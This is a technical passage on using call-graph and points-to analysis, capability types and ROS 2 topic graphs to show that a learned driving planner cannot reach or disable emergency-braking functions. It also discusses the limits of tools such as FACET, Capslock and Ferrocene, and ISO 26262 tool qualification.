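Signature matching has also become less precise. Many tools analyse LLVM's intermediate representation, which compilers such as Clang and rustc generate from source code. *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that LLVM 17 replaced all pointer types in this representation with a single one. A tool that matches signatures in this representation can no longer distinguish a function that takes a pointer to a log message from one that takes a pointer to a brake controller.

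In object-oriented code, many indirect calls are method calls on an object whose class is unknown until the program runs. Suppose the logger calls `listener.onFull()`, and `Listener` has two subclasses. `CounterReset` clears the fault counters, and `MonitorReset` also suppresses the brake. Class hierarchy analysis includes the `onFull()` method of every subclass, so it reports a path to the brake. Rapid type analysis starts from the same candidates but drops the methods of any class the program never instantiates. If only the workshop version of the software creates a `MonitorReset`, rapid type analysis doesn't report that path for the road version. *ArkAnalyzer* (2025), a framework for checking apps on the OpenHarmony operating system, offers both analyses.

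If the road version creates both kinds of object but passes only a `CounterReset` to the logger, rapid type analysis still raises a false alarm. To remove it, a tool must track each object from its creation to its use. *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015) describes such an analysis for C++. Variable type analysis has a similar aim but takes less computation. *A Relational Static Semantics for Call Graph Construction* (2019) groups it with the two class-based methods as efficient and conservative.

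Points-to analysis follows pointers of every kind, including function pointers. For each pointer *p* it computes a set Sol(*p*) of everything that *p* may point to. Krogstie, Själander and colleagues (2025), in *PIP*, set out the rules of the best-known version, Andersen's analysis, as constraints:

| C statement | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `p = &a` | *p* ⊇ {*a*} | *p* may point to *a* |
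| `p = q` | *p* ⊇ *q* | *p* may point to anything *q* may point to |
| `p = *q` | *p* ⊇ \**q* | the same, for a pointer loaded through *q* |
| `*p = q` | \**p* ⊇ *q* | the same, for a pointer stored through *p* |

The tool applies the rules repeatedly until no set grows. A call through *p* gets an edge to every function in Sol(*p*). Each new edge connects the call's arguments to the function's parameters, which can enlarge other sets, so the tool has to build the graph and the sets together. Andersen's analysis ignores the order of statements, so it would include `reset_monitor()` as a target even if `on_full` held that function only briefly during start-up.

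Andersen's analysis takes time proportional to the cube of the program's size in the worst case, but it is practical for programs of moderate size. Li and colleagues analysed 14 C programs of 12,000 to 620,000 lines. Andersen's analysis left an average of 37.9 possible targets per indirect call, or 25.9 when they also required a matching signature. Their tool, FACET, reduced the average to 5.2. FACET identifies the data structure field from which a call loads its function, then finds the functions that the program stores in that field. Excluding queries to a language model, the analysis took 2.9 seconds per thousand lines.

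A proof of call isolation could not use the graph with 5.2 targets per call, because FACET removes some edges based on assumptions it cannot check and uses a language model for the cases that its rules leave open. That is reasonable for finding bugs, and the graph helped Li and colleagues find 17. For uses that must not lose an edge, FACET also produces a graph that keeps every edge of the original graph. Even that graph is sound only if the original edges and FACET's additions together cover every call.

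A finer method can miss real targets. For one call in the web server nginx, signature matching gave 41 candidates, 25 of them real. Andersen's analysis found none, because the functions passed through an array that it could not follow. For call isolation, missing every real target is much worse than including 16 spurious ones, so a cautious tool would at least fall back on signature matching wherever a finer method finds no target.

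### A false alarm and two ways to remove it

Suppose the diagnostics team repairs the logging example. It registers a new function, `clear_counters()`, which leaves the brake alone, and keeps `reset_monitor()` for a menu that only workshop staff can open:

```
on_full    = clear_counters    # runs when the log buffer fills
on_service = reset_monitor     # runs from the workshop menu
```

The planner can no longer reach `suppress_brake()`. But the program still takes the address of `reset_monitor()`, whose signature matches the call in `flush()`, so signature matching reports the same path as before.

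Points-to analysis, which is finer, removes this false alarm. No statement copies `on_service` into `on_full`, so Sol(`on_full`) contains only `clear_counters()`. But the proof now depends on the analysis accounting for every assignment to `on_full`, including those made through other pointers or inside libraries.

The other option is to redesign the code so that a coarse analysis is enough. For example, the logger could pass its callback the number of messages it has just written, as an integer. `reset_monitor()` takes no arguments, so it would no longer match the call. This change is small, but it works only until somebody stores a function that takes an integer and leads to the brake.

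A more thorough redesign removes the callback. `flush()` sets a variable, `buffer_was_full`, and the diagnostics module checks the variable on its own schedule and calls `clear_counters()`. `flush()` then makes no indirect call, so even signature matching finds no path. However, signature matching would also find no path if the diagnostics module responded to the variable by calling `reset_monitor()`, even though the planner's log messages would then suppress the brake again. Engineers who replace a call with shared data therefore have to check what the other module does with the data.

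### Ferrocene's check on certified functions

Ferrous Systems makes Ferrocene, a version of the Rust compiler for safety-critical software. The company has certified part of `core`, Rust's most basic library, and its customers need to know that their certified code never calls the uncertified part. In *Callgraph analysis*, Jynn states this requirement mathematically by saying that the set of certified functions must be closed under function calls, meaning that every function a certified function calls must also be certified.

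The same idea can express call isolation. Let *S* be a set of functions that the planner may use, and let calls(*S*) be all the functions that members of *S* may call. The planner cannot reach a protected function if

$$E \subseteq S, \qquad \text{calls}(S) \subseteq S, \qquad S \cap P = \emptyset.$$

Every run of planner code starts in *S*, no call leaves *S*, and *S* contains no protected function. The search at the start of this section computes the smallest *S* that satisfies the first two conditions. In Ferrocene, programmers declare *S* by marking functions, and the tool checks each marked function's calls. The planner then cannot reach a new protected function until somebody marks it, whereas a search that uses a list of protected functions allows calls to the new function until somebody adds it to the list.

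Ferrocene checks the code in two passes. One runs during the quick check that programmers use while editing. It covers calls that aren't written as calls in the source code, such as Rust's `?` operator, which the compiler turns into a function call. For indirect calls, this pass reports an error where code converts an unmarked function into a function pointer and passes it to a marked function, without trying to work out the possible targets. If the logger accepted callbacks through a marked function, a vehicle version of this rule would report the line on which the diagnostics module registers `reset_monitor()`. A similar rule covers objects whose methods the program selects at run time.

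Generic code has to be checked in the later pass. A generic function might call `x.clone()` to copy a value `x` of any type `T`. Each type can have its own `clone()`, and some of these may be unmarked, so the tool cannot check the call without the specific type. The later pass runs during a full build, after the compiler has replaced `T` with the types the program actually uses. It follows calls from the program's roots, even across library boundaries. Jynn describes this pass as the reliable one, on which Ferrocene's certification depends.

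The check errs on the side of false alarms rather than missed calls. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!* explains that a user who wants to argue that a particular function is safe can exempt it with an `allow` attribute. A proof would have to include each exemption in its trusted base.

This is the closest industrial precedent for the vehicle check. The certified part of `core` meets ASIL B, the second-lowest of four levels in ISO 26262, and Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.02.0* reports that this part had grown from 2,903 to 5,169 functions. A vehicle team would need a separate mark that means "the planner may call this", because the emergency function would also be certified, probably to a higher level than the planner. With only the existing mark, a certified planner could call `suppress_brake()` without an error. Jynn expects the method to work for other properties, such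 as whether a call might make a program panic, Rust's term for stopping on an unrecoverable error.

### Capslock and its unanalysed calls

Google's Capslock searches programs written in Go for paths to privileged operations, such as opening a file or running another program. Google calls these operations "capabilities", but Capslock represents them as labels on functions, not as the unforgeable values of the object-capability model.

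Google has labelled the relevant functions of Go's standard library. Capslock builds its call graph with variable type analysis, according to *Know what your dependencies can do*. According to the pkg.go.dev documentation, it then runs two breadth-first searches, one forwards from the package under review and one backwards from the labelled functions. Together, the searches give an example path for each kind of operation. To adapt the method to a vehicle, engineers would label the protected functions instead.

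Google's *Examples* gives results for malicious code that an attacker added to copies of thousands of GitHub projects in August 2022, and for Capslock itself. The website deps.dev publishes results for Go packages, and the last column of the table shows the results for one package, with direct and indirect uses added together.

| Label | 2022 attack code | Capslock itself | A package on deps.dev |
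|---|---|---|---|
| Run other programs | 1 | 1 | – |
| Files | 1 | 2 | 141 |
| Network | 1 | – | 97 |
| Read system state | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Modify system state | 2 | – | – |
| Other operating-system functions | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Direct system calls | – | – | 69 |
| Arbitrary execution | – | – | 10 |
| Reflection | 1 | 2 | 134 |
| Unsafe pointers | – | 2 | 10 |
| Unanalysed | 1 | 2 | 151 |

Capslock marks a call path "unanalysed" when its own limitations prevent it from following the path. A few such entries hardly matter to a security reviewer deciding where to look first, but even one leaves a proof of call isolation incomplete, because the path might lead to a protected function. The `-noisy` option, described in Google's *Using Capslock*, makes the tool explore these functions anyway, but it produces more false alarms. Reflection and unsafe pointers need the same care, as do calls into C or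 assembly code, which Capslock reports but cannot analyse. A planner team would have to remove every such entry or justify it separately.

Zeros in all these rows would still not be a proof. Google's *Caveats* warns that certain data races, in which two threads use the same variable without coordination, can cause a Go program to call any library function. Capslock does not report these races. The search also stops at any function that Google has labelled safe, so one wrong label can hide every path through that function.

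Capslock is useful for detecting changes. McClintock and Dethridge found in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of package updates add a new kind of privileged operation, so alerts are rare enough to investigate every one. They also found that 9% of Go packages can run other programs through a dependency, which many users of those packages probably don't know. A planner team could run a similar comparison on every code change and stop the release whenever a new path to a protected function appears.

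The Rust Foundation has built an experimental version for Rust, cargo-capslock. It takes its call graph from LLVM's intermediate representation, and Harvey notes in *Measuring Least Privilege* that any LLVM-based compiler can produce the same input. The method could therefore extend to C++. But the tool cannot follow calls from Rust code into the C library, so it relies on labels for the functions above that point. In a 2026 talk, *using capslock analysis to develop seccomp filters for rust and other services*, Harvey estimates that Rust's standard library has 10,000 to 11,000 functions to classify.

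The talk includes an example of an apparent false alarm. Harvey wrote a small program that reads a JSON file and prints it neatly. The static analysis reported that the program might read system state through debugging code that looks up the user's language settings. When Harvey ran the program and traced its system calls, that code never ran. The trace covers only one input, so it does not prove that the path is impossible. For larger programs, the reports become hard to handle. The analysis of the server behind Rust's package registry produced about four gigabytes of output.

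### How call graphs compare with capability types

A call-graph search needs almost no annotation. The lists of entry points and protected functions might fit on one page, and the planner's source code doesn't change. Capability types require both changes to the source code, such as the new `BrakeControl` object, and declared limits for the planner and the callbacks.

Types are better suited than a call graph search to a program that several companies write. A supplier can compile the diagnostics module separately against the declared type of the logger's callback, without showing the planner team the source code. A call graph has to cover every module. A change in the diagnostics module can create a path from the planner even if the planner hasn't changed, so the team has to repeat the search for every release of every module.

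If a supplier withholds its source code, the tool must make assumptions about what the missing code does. Krogstie and colleagues show how to make sound assumptions for C without supposing that the missing code could do anything. Their analysis tracks which functions and data the missing code could obtain, either because the known code exports their names or because it passes out a pointer to them. It then assumes that the missing code can use any of these, but nothing else in the known code.

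If the planner calls a closed-source inference library and the vehicle's program exports the name `suppress_brake`, as C does by default, the analysis would have to report a path because the library could call that function. Declaring the function `static`, which hides its name from other files, would remove the path as long as no pointer to the function escapes. On 3,659 C files, Krogstie and colleagues' way of storing information about what escapes made their solver 15 times faster than the best earlier techniques, and a further refinement nearly doubled its speed.

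Searching the call graph is much the better choice for existing C++ code, because C++ has no capability types and a rewrite would be expensive. The code is still hard to analyse. `std::function<void()>` typically calls its stored callback through an internal pointer whose signature is the same for every callback of that type. Signature matching would therefore connect the logger to all such callbacks in the vehicle.

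The C++ compiler Clang offers something between the two methods. Clang's *Function Effect Analysis* describes an attribute, `nonblocking`, that declares that a function never waits for a lock or allocates memory. Clang then checks every function called by the declared one. Each must carry the attribute too, or be in the same source file and pass the same check. Calls through a function pointer produce a warning unless the pointer's type has the attribute. With a similar attribute for "does not touch the brake", Clang would warn where the diagnostics module registers `reset_monitor()`. No such attribute exists, so someone would have to add it to the compiler. Programmers would also have to avoid `std::function`, which discards these attributes.

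A call-graph tool also differs in its error reports, which show the chain of calls that leads to the fault. For one privileged operation in its own code, Capslock lists six functions, from `main` to the one that runs another program, with the file and line of each call. In the logging example, a path of five functions would explain the fault to someone who had never seen the code. But if one step comes from signature matching, an engineer must check whether that call can really happen.

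A type error gives a line and two incompatible sets of capabilities. An error on line A of the typed example is ideal because it appears where the diagnostics team made its mistake. An error on line B shows that the planner would hold the brake capability but not which call would use it, so an engineer has to trace the connection by hand.

### Using both methods on one vehicle

A manufacturer with old C++ code and a new planner in a language with capability types could divide the proof between the two methods. The types would show that the planner calls C++ code only through a fixed set of functions. The call-graph search would start from those functions and show that none of them leads to a protected function. If the C++ code can call back into the planner, the graph needs edges for those calls too.

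Engineers can also use a call graph to find routes to the brake that they forgot to put behind a capability. A backward search from the functions that write to the vehicle's network and hardware registers would list every function that can reach them. The engineers could then examine the listed functions that require no capability and close the routes that could affect the brake.

Types can in turn reduce the call graph's false alarms. If the logger's callback type excludes all protected capabilities, the tool can drop the edge from `flush()` to `reset_monitor()` without points-to analysis. But the type check and the graph search are then no longer independent, because an unchecked cast that let the wrong callback through would also hide the path from the search. A team that wants the call graph as a second line of evidence should keep those edges and investigate the extra alarms by hand.

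## Calls that the analysis misses

Signature matching found the path to `suppress_brake()` because the start-up code stores `reset_monitor()` by name. Suppose the diagnostics team moves that choice into a configuration file, so that a workshop can change the callback without a new build:

```
# in the file logger.conf:
on_full = reset_monitor

# at start-up, the logging library runs:
name = read_setting("logger.conf", "on_full")
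on_full = find_function(name)
```

`find_function()` looks up a function by name while the program runs. C and C++ programs on Linux can do this with `dlsym()`, which searches the names that the program and its libraries export.

On the road, nothing changes. The buffer still fills after about seven minutes, and `reset_monitor()` still suppresses the brake. But no statement in the program now uses `reset_monitor()` as a value, so signature matching has no candidate for the call in `flush()`:

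```
plan          -> decode, publish_trajectory, log_event
log_event     -> flush
flush         -> (no target found)
reset_monitor -> suppress_brake
```

The search stops at `flush()`, so the tool wrongly reports that the planner is isolated from the emergency functions. Points-to analysis gives the same wrong result if it has no rule for `find_function()`, because it then finds nothing that `on_full` could point to.

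A conservative tool would treat `find_function()` as able to return any function whose name the program exports. This restores the missing path but also adds many paths that cannot occur. The tool cannot shorten the list using the code alone, because the file determines which function runs. If the file named `clear_counters`, the planner could not reach the brake, but editing that line could make the vehicle unsafe again without changing the compiled program. A proof of isolation therefore has to cover the file as well as the code.

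### Plug-ins, library callbacks and other languages

A plug-in is a library that a program loads while it runs. If the analyst doesn't have the plug-in, its functions are missing from the call graph. Inference libraries use plug-ins for network operations they don't support. NVIDIA's TensorRT, for example, looks up such operations by names stored in the model file. The proof therefore still holds after retraining only if the new model file doesn't bring in new plug-in code.

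Frameworks also call functions that no application code calls. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an app that calls `execute()` on a background task, after which the Android framework runs the app's `doInBackground()`. Message-passing software in vehicles works similarly. A module registers a function for one type of message, and the middleware calls it when a message of that type arrives. A tool that analyses the module without the middleware needs a hand-written description of this behaviour, or it will miss the call.

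Samhi and colleagues ran 13 static analysis tools on 1,000 Android apps and compared the resulting call graphs with the methods that ran during five minutes of random input. The tools missed 61% of those methods on average and at least 40% in the best case. The random input ran only about 8% of each app's methods, so the graphs probably lacked many more. The more precise call graphs also tended to miss more methods.

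Python is also difficult to analyse because a name can refer to different objects at different times, so a tool often cannot tell which function a call will run. In *Verification of the learned model*, their guidance for autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan found no methods for analysing Python beyond simple linear analyses. Their newest reference dates from 2020, so tools may have improved since.

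When Python code calls C++, a binding library usually connects the two through a table of names that it fills at start-up. A tool that analyzes only one of the languages misses the call, because the Python code has the function's name but not its body, and the C++ code doesn't contain the caller. Engineers have to join the two call graphs themselves or avoid running Python in the vehicle.

Code on a graphics processor (GPU) cannot directly call a function on the main processor. But CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, lets a program queue a function to run on the main processor after earlier GPU work finishes. NVIDIA's closed-source driver makes that call, so a tool with no model of the driver could miss the path if the planner queued a function that led to `reset_monitor()`. The simplest precaution is to list every function that the planner passes to the driver as an entry point.

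### What the Java studies found

Rafieian and colleagues ran Java programs, recorded their calls and looked for each call in the call graphs built by three tools, WALA, OPAL and Soot. A recorded call absent from a graph is a definite miss. Most of the 1,459 misses came from 28 real-world programs that all three tools analysed. On these programs, WALA missed 241 calls, OPAL 507 and Soot 606, even though the researchers switched on every option meant to improve soundness. The counts leave out calls made by Java's own library, so they exclude many callbacks.

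One cause closely resembles the configuration-file fault. OPAL can follow a Java program that creates an object from a class name written directly in the call, but if the program first puts the name in a variable, OPAL omits the calls that depend on it. Other causes are harder to anticipate. In one program, WALA could not track an object that the program stored in a hash map and later retrieved, because WALA had no rule for that kind of map.

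Analysis tools miss some calls by design. When researchers reported that WALA missed calls because of exceptions that Java throws implicitly, its maintainers called this an intended trade-off and said they should document it better. Soot's maintainers fixed three of the five problems that the researchers reported.

Zhong, Wold and Windmann (2026), in *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth*, looked for errors without recording any calls. They checked whether finer analyses found only edges that coarser ones had also found, as expected. Rapid type analysis, for instance, should only remove edges from the graph that class hierarchy analysis produces. If it adds one, either the coarser analysis missed a real call or the finer one included a call that cannot happen.

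Researchers tested four frameworks on a benchmark of more than 125 Java programs and found violations in all four. In WALA, they switched on object sensitivity, which separates objects by where the program creates them. This should have removed edges, but it produced 516 violations across four algorithms. The option had also activated code that guesses the targets of calls made through reflection, many of which WALA had ignored under its basic settings.

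In SootUp, class hierarchy analysis missed callbacks written as lambdas, which are unnamed functions defined where the program uses them. Rapid type analysis found these callbacks, even though class hierarchy analysis is in theory the safer of the two. Engineers therefore can't make a call graph sound just by choosing the coarsest setting. The 110 violations in Doop came from spurious edges, not missed calls.

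The Java percentages do not predict how many calls a tool would miss in a driving stack. C++ has no equivalent of Java's run-time reflection, and its compilers turn lambdas into ordinary functions that a tool can detect. But C and C++ allow pointer arithmetic, unchecked casts and memory errors, which Java largely prevents. The tools are still likely to fail in the same way. An analyser needs a rule for each construct that can lead to a call, and where it has none, it may omit the call without warning.

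### Missing targets in C and C++

Li and colleagues provide the closest comparable figures for C. They ran their 14 C programs, which include web servers and databases, and recorded the functions that 2,078 indirect calls reached. They then compared these with the targets that several tools had predicted:

| Analysis | Observed targets found, on average | Calls left with no target |
|---|---|---|
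| Andersen's analysis with a signature filter | 77.2% | 518 |
| TypeDive | 82.7% | 119 |
| KallGraph | 76.4% | 645 |
| TFA | 70.4% | 290 |
| TypeCopilot | 92.3% | 114 |
| FACET without its language model | 94.5% | 124 |
| FACET | 98.4% | 24 |

Even FACET missed 157 of the 3,683 pairs of a call and its target observed in the test runs. It may have missed more, since those runs did not exercise every call.

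Compiler settings also affect the results. In the database redis, 398 indirect calls use a pointer that the source code assigns through an integer. When the researchers compiled redis without optimisation, the conversion remained in the compiler's intermediate code, and Andersen's analysis found no targets for any of these calls. FACET depends on debug information. When the researchers removed this information from two programs, FACET's graph was no better than the one it started from.

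Compiler optimisation can also cause the analysis to miss calls. *SoK* (Du, Kemerlis and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools that match a call to its targets by signature and by the data structures that hold the function pointer. Many target sets were missing or empty because the implementations fell short of their designs, and compiler optimisations made all five approaches unsound. A vehicle team could analyse the code before optimisation, but the proof would then depend on the optimiser adding no new calls.

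These results may not hold for a C++ driving stack. Virtual methods and `std::function` add indirect calls that the C programs do not have, and none of the 14 programs came from a vehicle.

A memory error can overwrite a stored callback such as `on_full`, causing the program to make a call that is missing from the call graph. Such errors can defeat capability types in the same way. Khlaaf and Ryan ran Polyspace, a commercial analyser, on the C and C++ code of YOLO, a widely used object-recognition network, and found buffer vulnerabilities that could allow such overwrites.

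### Ban the construct, flag it or warn about it

The most direct fix is to ban constructs the tool cannot follow. MISRA C, a set of coding rules common in the car industry, forbids conversions between a function pointer and any other type. `dlsym()` returns a general pointer, so converting its result to a function pointer breaks this rule. A team can deviate from the rule if it documents the reason.

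The diagnostics team can keep its configuration file if it replaces the lookup with a fixed list:

```
callback_for(name):
    if name is "clear_counters": return clear_counters
    if name is "do_nothing":     return do_nothing
    stop with an error
```

The file can now select only functions named in the source code, and signature matching finds both. If someone adds `reset_monitor` to the list, the path to the brake reappears in the graph. Ferrocene's rule for function pointers is similarly strict.

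Existing code can often be rewritten this way. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent 47 cases in which a Java analysis tool had missed a call, and asked it to remove the cause of each miss without changing what the program did. The agent succeeded in 30 cases (64%). In the other 17, the program used a library function with no safe replacement, or its behaviour depended on information available only at run time.

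Where a team can't ban a construct, it can treat every unresolved call as a violation. The tool would then not report isolation for the configuration-file example, because the planner can reach `flush()`, which contains an unresolved call. Calls into code the tool doesn't have would also count as unresolved. Engineers would need to examine only the unresolved calls that the planner can reach.

Li and colleagues' results for nginx suggest that this rule would catch most of the gaps. Andersen's analysis found no target for 36 of the 120 observed calls, and on average found 69.3% of a call's targets. If it had found every target of the other 84 calls, the average would have been 70%, so nearly all the shortfall came from the 36 visibly unresolved calls. The rule does not catch a call with an incomplete list of targets. For example, if the tool found `clear_counters()` for `on_full` but missed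 `reset_monitor()`, the call would look resolved.

A weaker form of the same idea is to have the analyser warn when it may have missed a call. For each missed call, Rafieian and colleagues had an AI agent find where the analyser's own code lost the edge and add a warning that prints whenever the analyser runs that code on a new program. They estimated the warnings' coverage by learning them from 80% of their programs and checking them against the rest. The warnings covered 92% of the missed calls for OPAL, 82% for Soot and 74% for WALA, although WALA's results varied widely between splits. In a direct test on eight new programs, the warnings flagged 23 of 29 causes of missed calls.

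The warnings help in deciding where to look, but they miss up to a quarter of the problems, so the absence of a warning proves little. Small programs written to test analysers accounted for only 2.9% of the missed calls in real programs, so a vehicle team would need to develop its warnings from driving software.

### Checking the compiled program

Engineers can also build the call graph from the finished machine code. That graph reflects what the compiler and linker did, and it can include suppliers' libraries that come without source code. But machine code lacks most of the types and variable names that help a tool narrow the targets of an indirect call.

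*iResolveX* (Santra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a conservative analysis of machine code, then uses machine learning to remove unlikely call targets. In tests, the conservative stage found 98.2% of the real targets. The full method removed 44.3% of the candidates and still found 97.8% of the real targets. Santra and colleagues call the conservative stage sound, but it missed 1.8% of the real targets, so its soundness must depend on assumptions that real programs sometimes break.

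*BPA-X* (Zhang, Santra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main assumption behind this kind of analysis. The tool divides memory into blocks, such as an array or a structure, and assumes that adding a number to a pointer never moves it into another block. A buffer overflow violates this assumption. The tool also needs to know where each function begins. Zhang and colleagues took this from symbol tables, which a manufacturer has for its own code but perhaps not for a supplier's. They designed the method to work across processor types but tested it only on x86 and x64, whereas NVIDIA's driving computers use Arm processors.

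A formal proof of the analyser removes some of this doubt. *Formally Verified Binary-level Pointer Analysis* (Verbeek, Shokri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with a proof, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that it accounts for every state the program can reach through the jumps and calls it resolves. In binaries with more than a million instructions in total, the method left at least one jump or call unresolved in 5.41% of functions. At that rate, a vehicle program with 10,000 functions would have about 540 to examine by hand, minus any that the planner cannot reach. The method also does not handle concurrency, which a driving stack uses constantly.

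AI agents are not yet a dependable substitute. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026) tested how well they recover the targets of indirect calls from machine code. The agents often mistook a callback variable defined inside the program for an external one, and so missed the function it held. `on_full` is this kind of variable. Any path to the brake that an agent finds is worth checking, but failing to find one does not show that the planner is isolated.

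Analyzing the machine code does not solve the configuration-file problem either. The compiled program contains `find_function()` and the name of the setting, but the setting's value, which selects `reset_monitor()`, is only in the file.

### Everything else the proof relies on

Even with a complete call graph, the proof is valid only if the rest of the trusted base is correct. That base includes the compiler if the analysis reads source code or the compiler's intermediate code, because a compiler bug could produce a call that appears in neither. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, removes most of this risk for C, but it does not compile C++.

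Compilers also insert calls that don't appear in the source code. In C++, an object's destructor runs automatically when the object goes out of scope. If a local logger's destructor calls `flush()`, the planner can reach `flush()` at a closing brace. A tool that works on the compiler's intermediate code includes this call, but a simpler tool that searches the source text may miss it.

The linker determines which function each name refers to. If two libraries both define `flush()`, the analyser may examine one while the linker selects the other. With dynamic linking, this selection doesn't happen until the program starts, and on Linux the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` can substitute a function from another library. Engineers can reduce this risk by linking everything in advance and comparing the linker's record of its selections with the call graph.

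The analyser can also have bugs. Engineers can test it by planting known faults, such as the direct, callback and configuration-file versions of the logging example, and checking that it reports each one. They can also record calls during ordinary vehicle tests and look for them in the graph, as Rafieian and colleagues did for Java. If any recorded call is missing, the graph is unsound. If none is missing, the graph is more likely to be sound, but this doesn't prove it.

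Hand-written exemptions may become wrong as the code changes. Suppose an engineer exempts the call in `flush()` because its callback only clears counters. If another team later changes the callback to also reset the monitor, the exemption hides the new path. Each exemption should therefore include a reason and expire when the code it depends on changes.

A manufacturer may use one source tree for several car models, with build settings that determine which code the compiler includes. If the analyst leaves out the workshop code but the factory build includes it, the proof does not apply to the program in the car. Each combination of settings that the manufacturer ships needs its own call graph.

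The list of protected functions is the hardest item to check automatically. Suppose a supplier adds `set_brake_threshold()`, which changes how close an obstacle must be before the car brakes. With a threshold of zero, the emergency brake would never act in time. The tool will not report a path to this function until somebody adds it to the list. Engineers can look for omissions by listing every function that writes to a variable the emergency function reads, then deciding which need protection. This search also depends on the points-to analysis, because a function may write to the variable through a pointer.

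### Confidence in tools under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires developers to assess how far they can rely on the software tools they use for safety-related work. They ask whether a malfunction in a tool could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If so, they judge how likely they are to prevent or catch the malfunction. The answers determine a tool confidence level from TCL1 to TCL3, and tools at higher levels need more evidence.

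| Could a malfunction affect safety? | Confidence in preventing or catching it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A call-graph tool that misses an edge could fail to detect a path to the brake, so its malfunctions can affect safety. If the isolation claim relies on this tool alone, nothing else is likely to reveal the mistake, and the team would probably have to assign TCL3. Capability types that check the same property could justify a lower level, as long as the call-graph tool has not used them to discard edges.

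A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four ways to qualify a tool: a record of successful use, an assessment of how its makers developed it, validation of the tool itself, and development according to a safety standard. At TCL3, the standard most strongly recommends the last two for software at the two highest safety levels. None of the research tools described here was built for this purpose, so a manufacturer would have to do much of the qualification work itself or buy a commercial tool.

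Qualification gives confidence that an analyser meets its specification for a stated use, but it does not make the analyser sound. A tool documented as ignoring functions looked up through `dlsym()` will still ignore them after qualification. The team has to turn each limitation in the manual into a coding rule or an additional check.

### Why each update needs a fresh proof

Call isolation is a property of the whole program, so a change to any module, configuration file, compiler option or supplier's library can break it. A new version of the analyser also needs attention, because the team qualified a specific version and settings.

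Engineers can reuse the edges an earlier analysis found inside a module if neither the module's code nor the assumptions about its inputs have changed. They still have to reconnect the modules, recompute any points-to sets that the change affects, and repeat the search from the planner. At FACET's rate of 2.9 seconds per thousand lines, ten million lines would take about eight hours, although points-to analysis may take disproportionately longer on a program that large. Reviewing new alarms and old exemptions will probably take longer than running the tool.

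Separate updates create more combinations of modules to check. If three suppliers each release a new version of one module, and a vehicle can install them in any order, there are eight combinations of old and new modules. The manufacturer has to check all eight or prevent the vehicle from running the unchecked ones.

One way to do this is to store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for every program, library, plug-in and configuration file that the proof covers. At start-up, the vehicle compares the hashes of the installed files with the stored ones and keeps the planner disabled if they differ. In the logging example, the planner would stay disabled if a workshop changed `clear_counters` to `reset_monitor` in `logger.conf` without a new proof.

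## Influence that needs no call

Even if the call graph is complete and contains no path from the planner to `suppress_brake()`, the planner can still disable or delay the brake through messages, memory or shared hardware.

### Messages and the graph of topics

Modules in a driving stack usually exchange data through publish/subscribe middleware. A common choice is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, on which the open-source driving stack Autoware runs. A module publishes messages under a topic name, and other modules subscribe to that name by registering a callback:

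```
# planner
output = create_publisher("/planning/trajectory")
output.publish(path)

# controller, in another process
subscribe("/planning/trajectory", on_path)
```

The planner's chain of calls ends inside the middleware, which carries the message to the other process and runs `on_path()` there. In *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024), Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl explain that publishers and subscribers do not know each other's identities. The middleware connects them only because both pass it the same text string at run time.

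Engineers therefore need a second graph, whose nodes are modules and topics. Edges lead from each module to the topics it publishes, and from each topic to the modules that subscribe to it. Engineers can search this graph the same way they search a call graph.

Autoware normally plans with hand-written rules, but Autoware Foundation's *Planning* describes a launch setting that uses a learned planner instead. With that setting, one path through the graph is:

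```
learned planner -> /planning/trajectory_generator/trajectory
                -> planning validator
                -> /planning/trajectory
                -> controller
                -> predicted path
                -> emergency braking
```

The launch setting also changes which topic the validator reads, so engineers have to build the graph from the configuration files as well as the code.

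The last step is there because Autoware's emergency braking looks for obstacles along the path the controller predicts the car will take. If no obstacle lies on that path, the module skips the collision check, according to the Autoware Foundation's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*.

Suppose the planner proposes a swerve around a parked van on a wet road. The controller predicts that the car will follow the swerve, but the tyres slip and the car goes straight. The predicted path is clear, so the check on that path does not trigger the brake. Every message is well formed, and no module calls a protected function.

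By default, the emergency braking also checks a path it calculates from the car's measured speed and turning rate. That path leads into the van, so it could still trigger the brake, but it is at most 10 metres long. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a car that brakes at the module's assumed 3 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 3) ≈ 16.7 metres to stop. Braking would make the crash less severe but probably not prevent it. Engineers can lengthen the path, but according to the documentation, a longer path tends to bend out of the lane and cause unnecessary stops.

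The brake signal also travels as a message. Autoware's emergency braking requests a stop by reporting an error on the topic `/diagnostics`, where the planning component publishes its own status. A planner that flooded this topic could delay the request, or fill the receiver's queue so that the request is lost. This is an inference from the published interfaces, but an experiment on an earlier version of Autoware shows that flooding can make the middleware lose messages.

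### Late, lost and reordered messages

*Xronos* (Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with Autoware.Auto 1.0, in which the vehicle interface publishes the car's gear on one topic and its speed on another. ROS 2 delivered the messages within each topic in order, but it does not guarantee any order between topics. The researchers sent four messages in sequence: "drive", a positive speed, "reverse" and a negative speed. If the negative speed arrives before "reverse", the receiver's data show a car moving backwards in a forward gear.

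Each test ran 300,000 times. Without stress on the system, a test that treated the swap as an error would still pass 99.8% of the time, so a developer could easily miss the problem. When the sequence repeated more than once per millisecond, errors became about a hundred times as common, and the middleware dropped messages because its buffers were too small. Real sensors send data far less often, so the stress test shows how the middleware fails but not how often it would fail on the road.

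These tests used Autoware's planner as the receiver. An emergency function could make the same mistake if it used the gear and the speed to decide whether to look ahead or behind.

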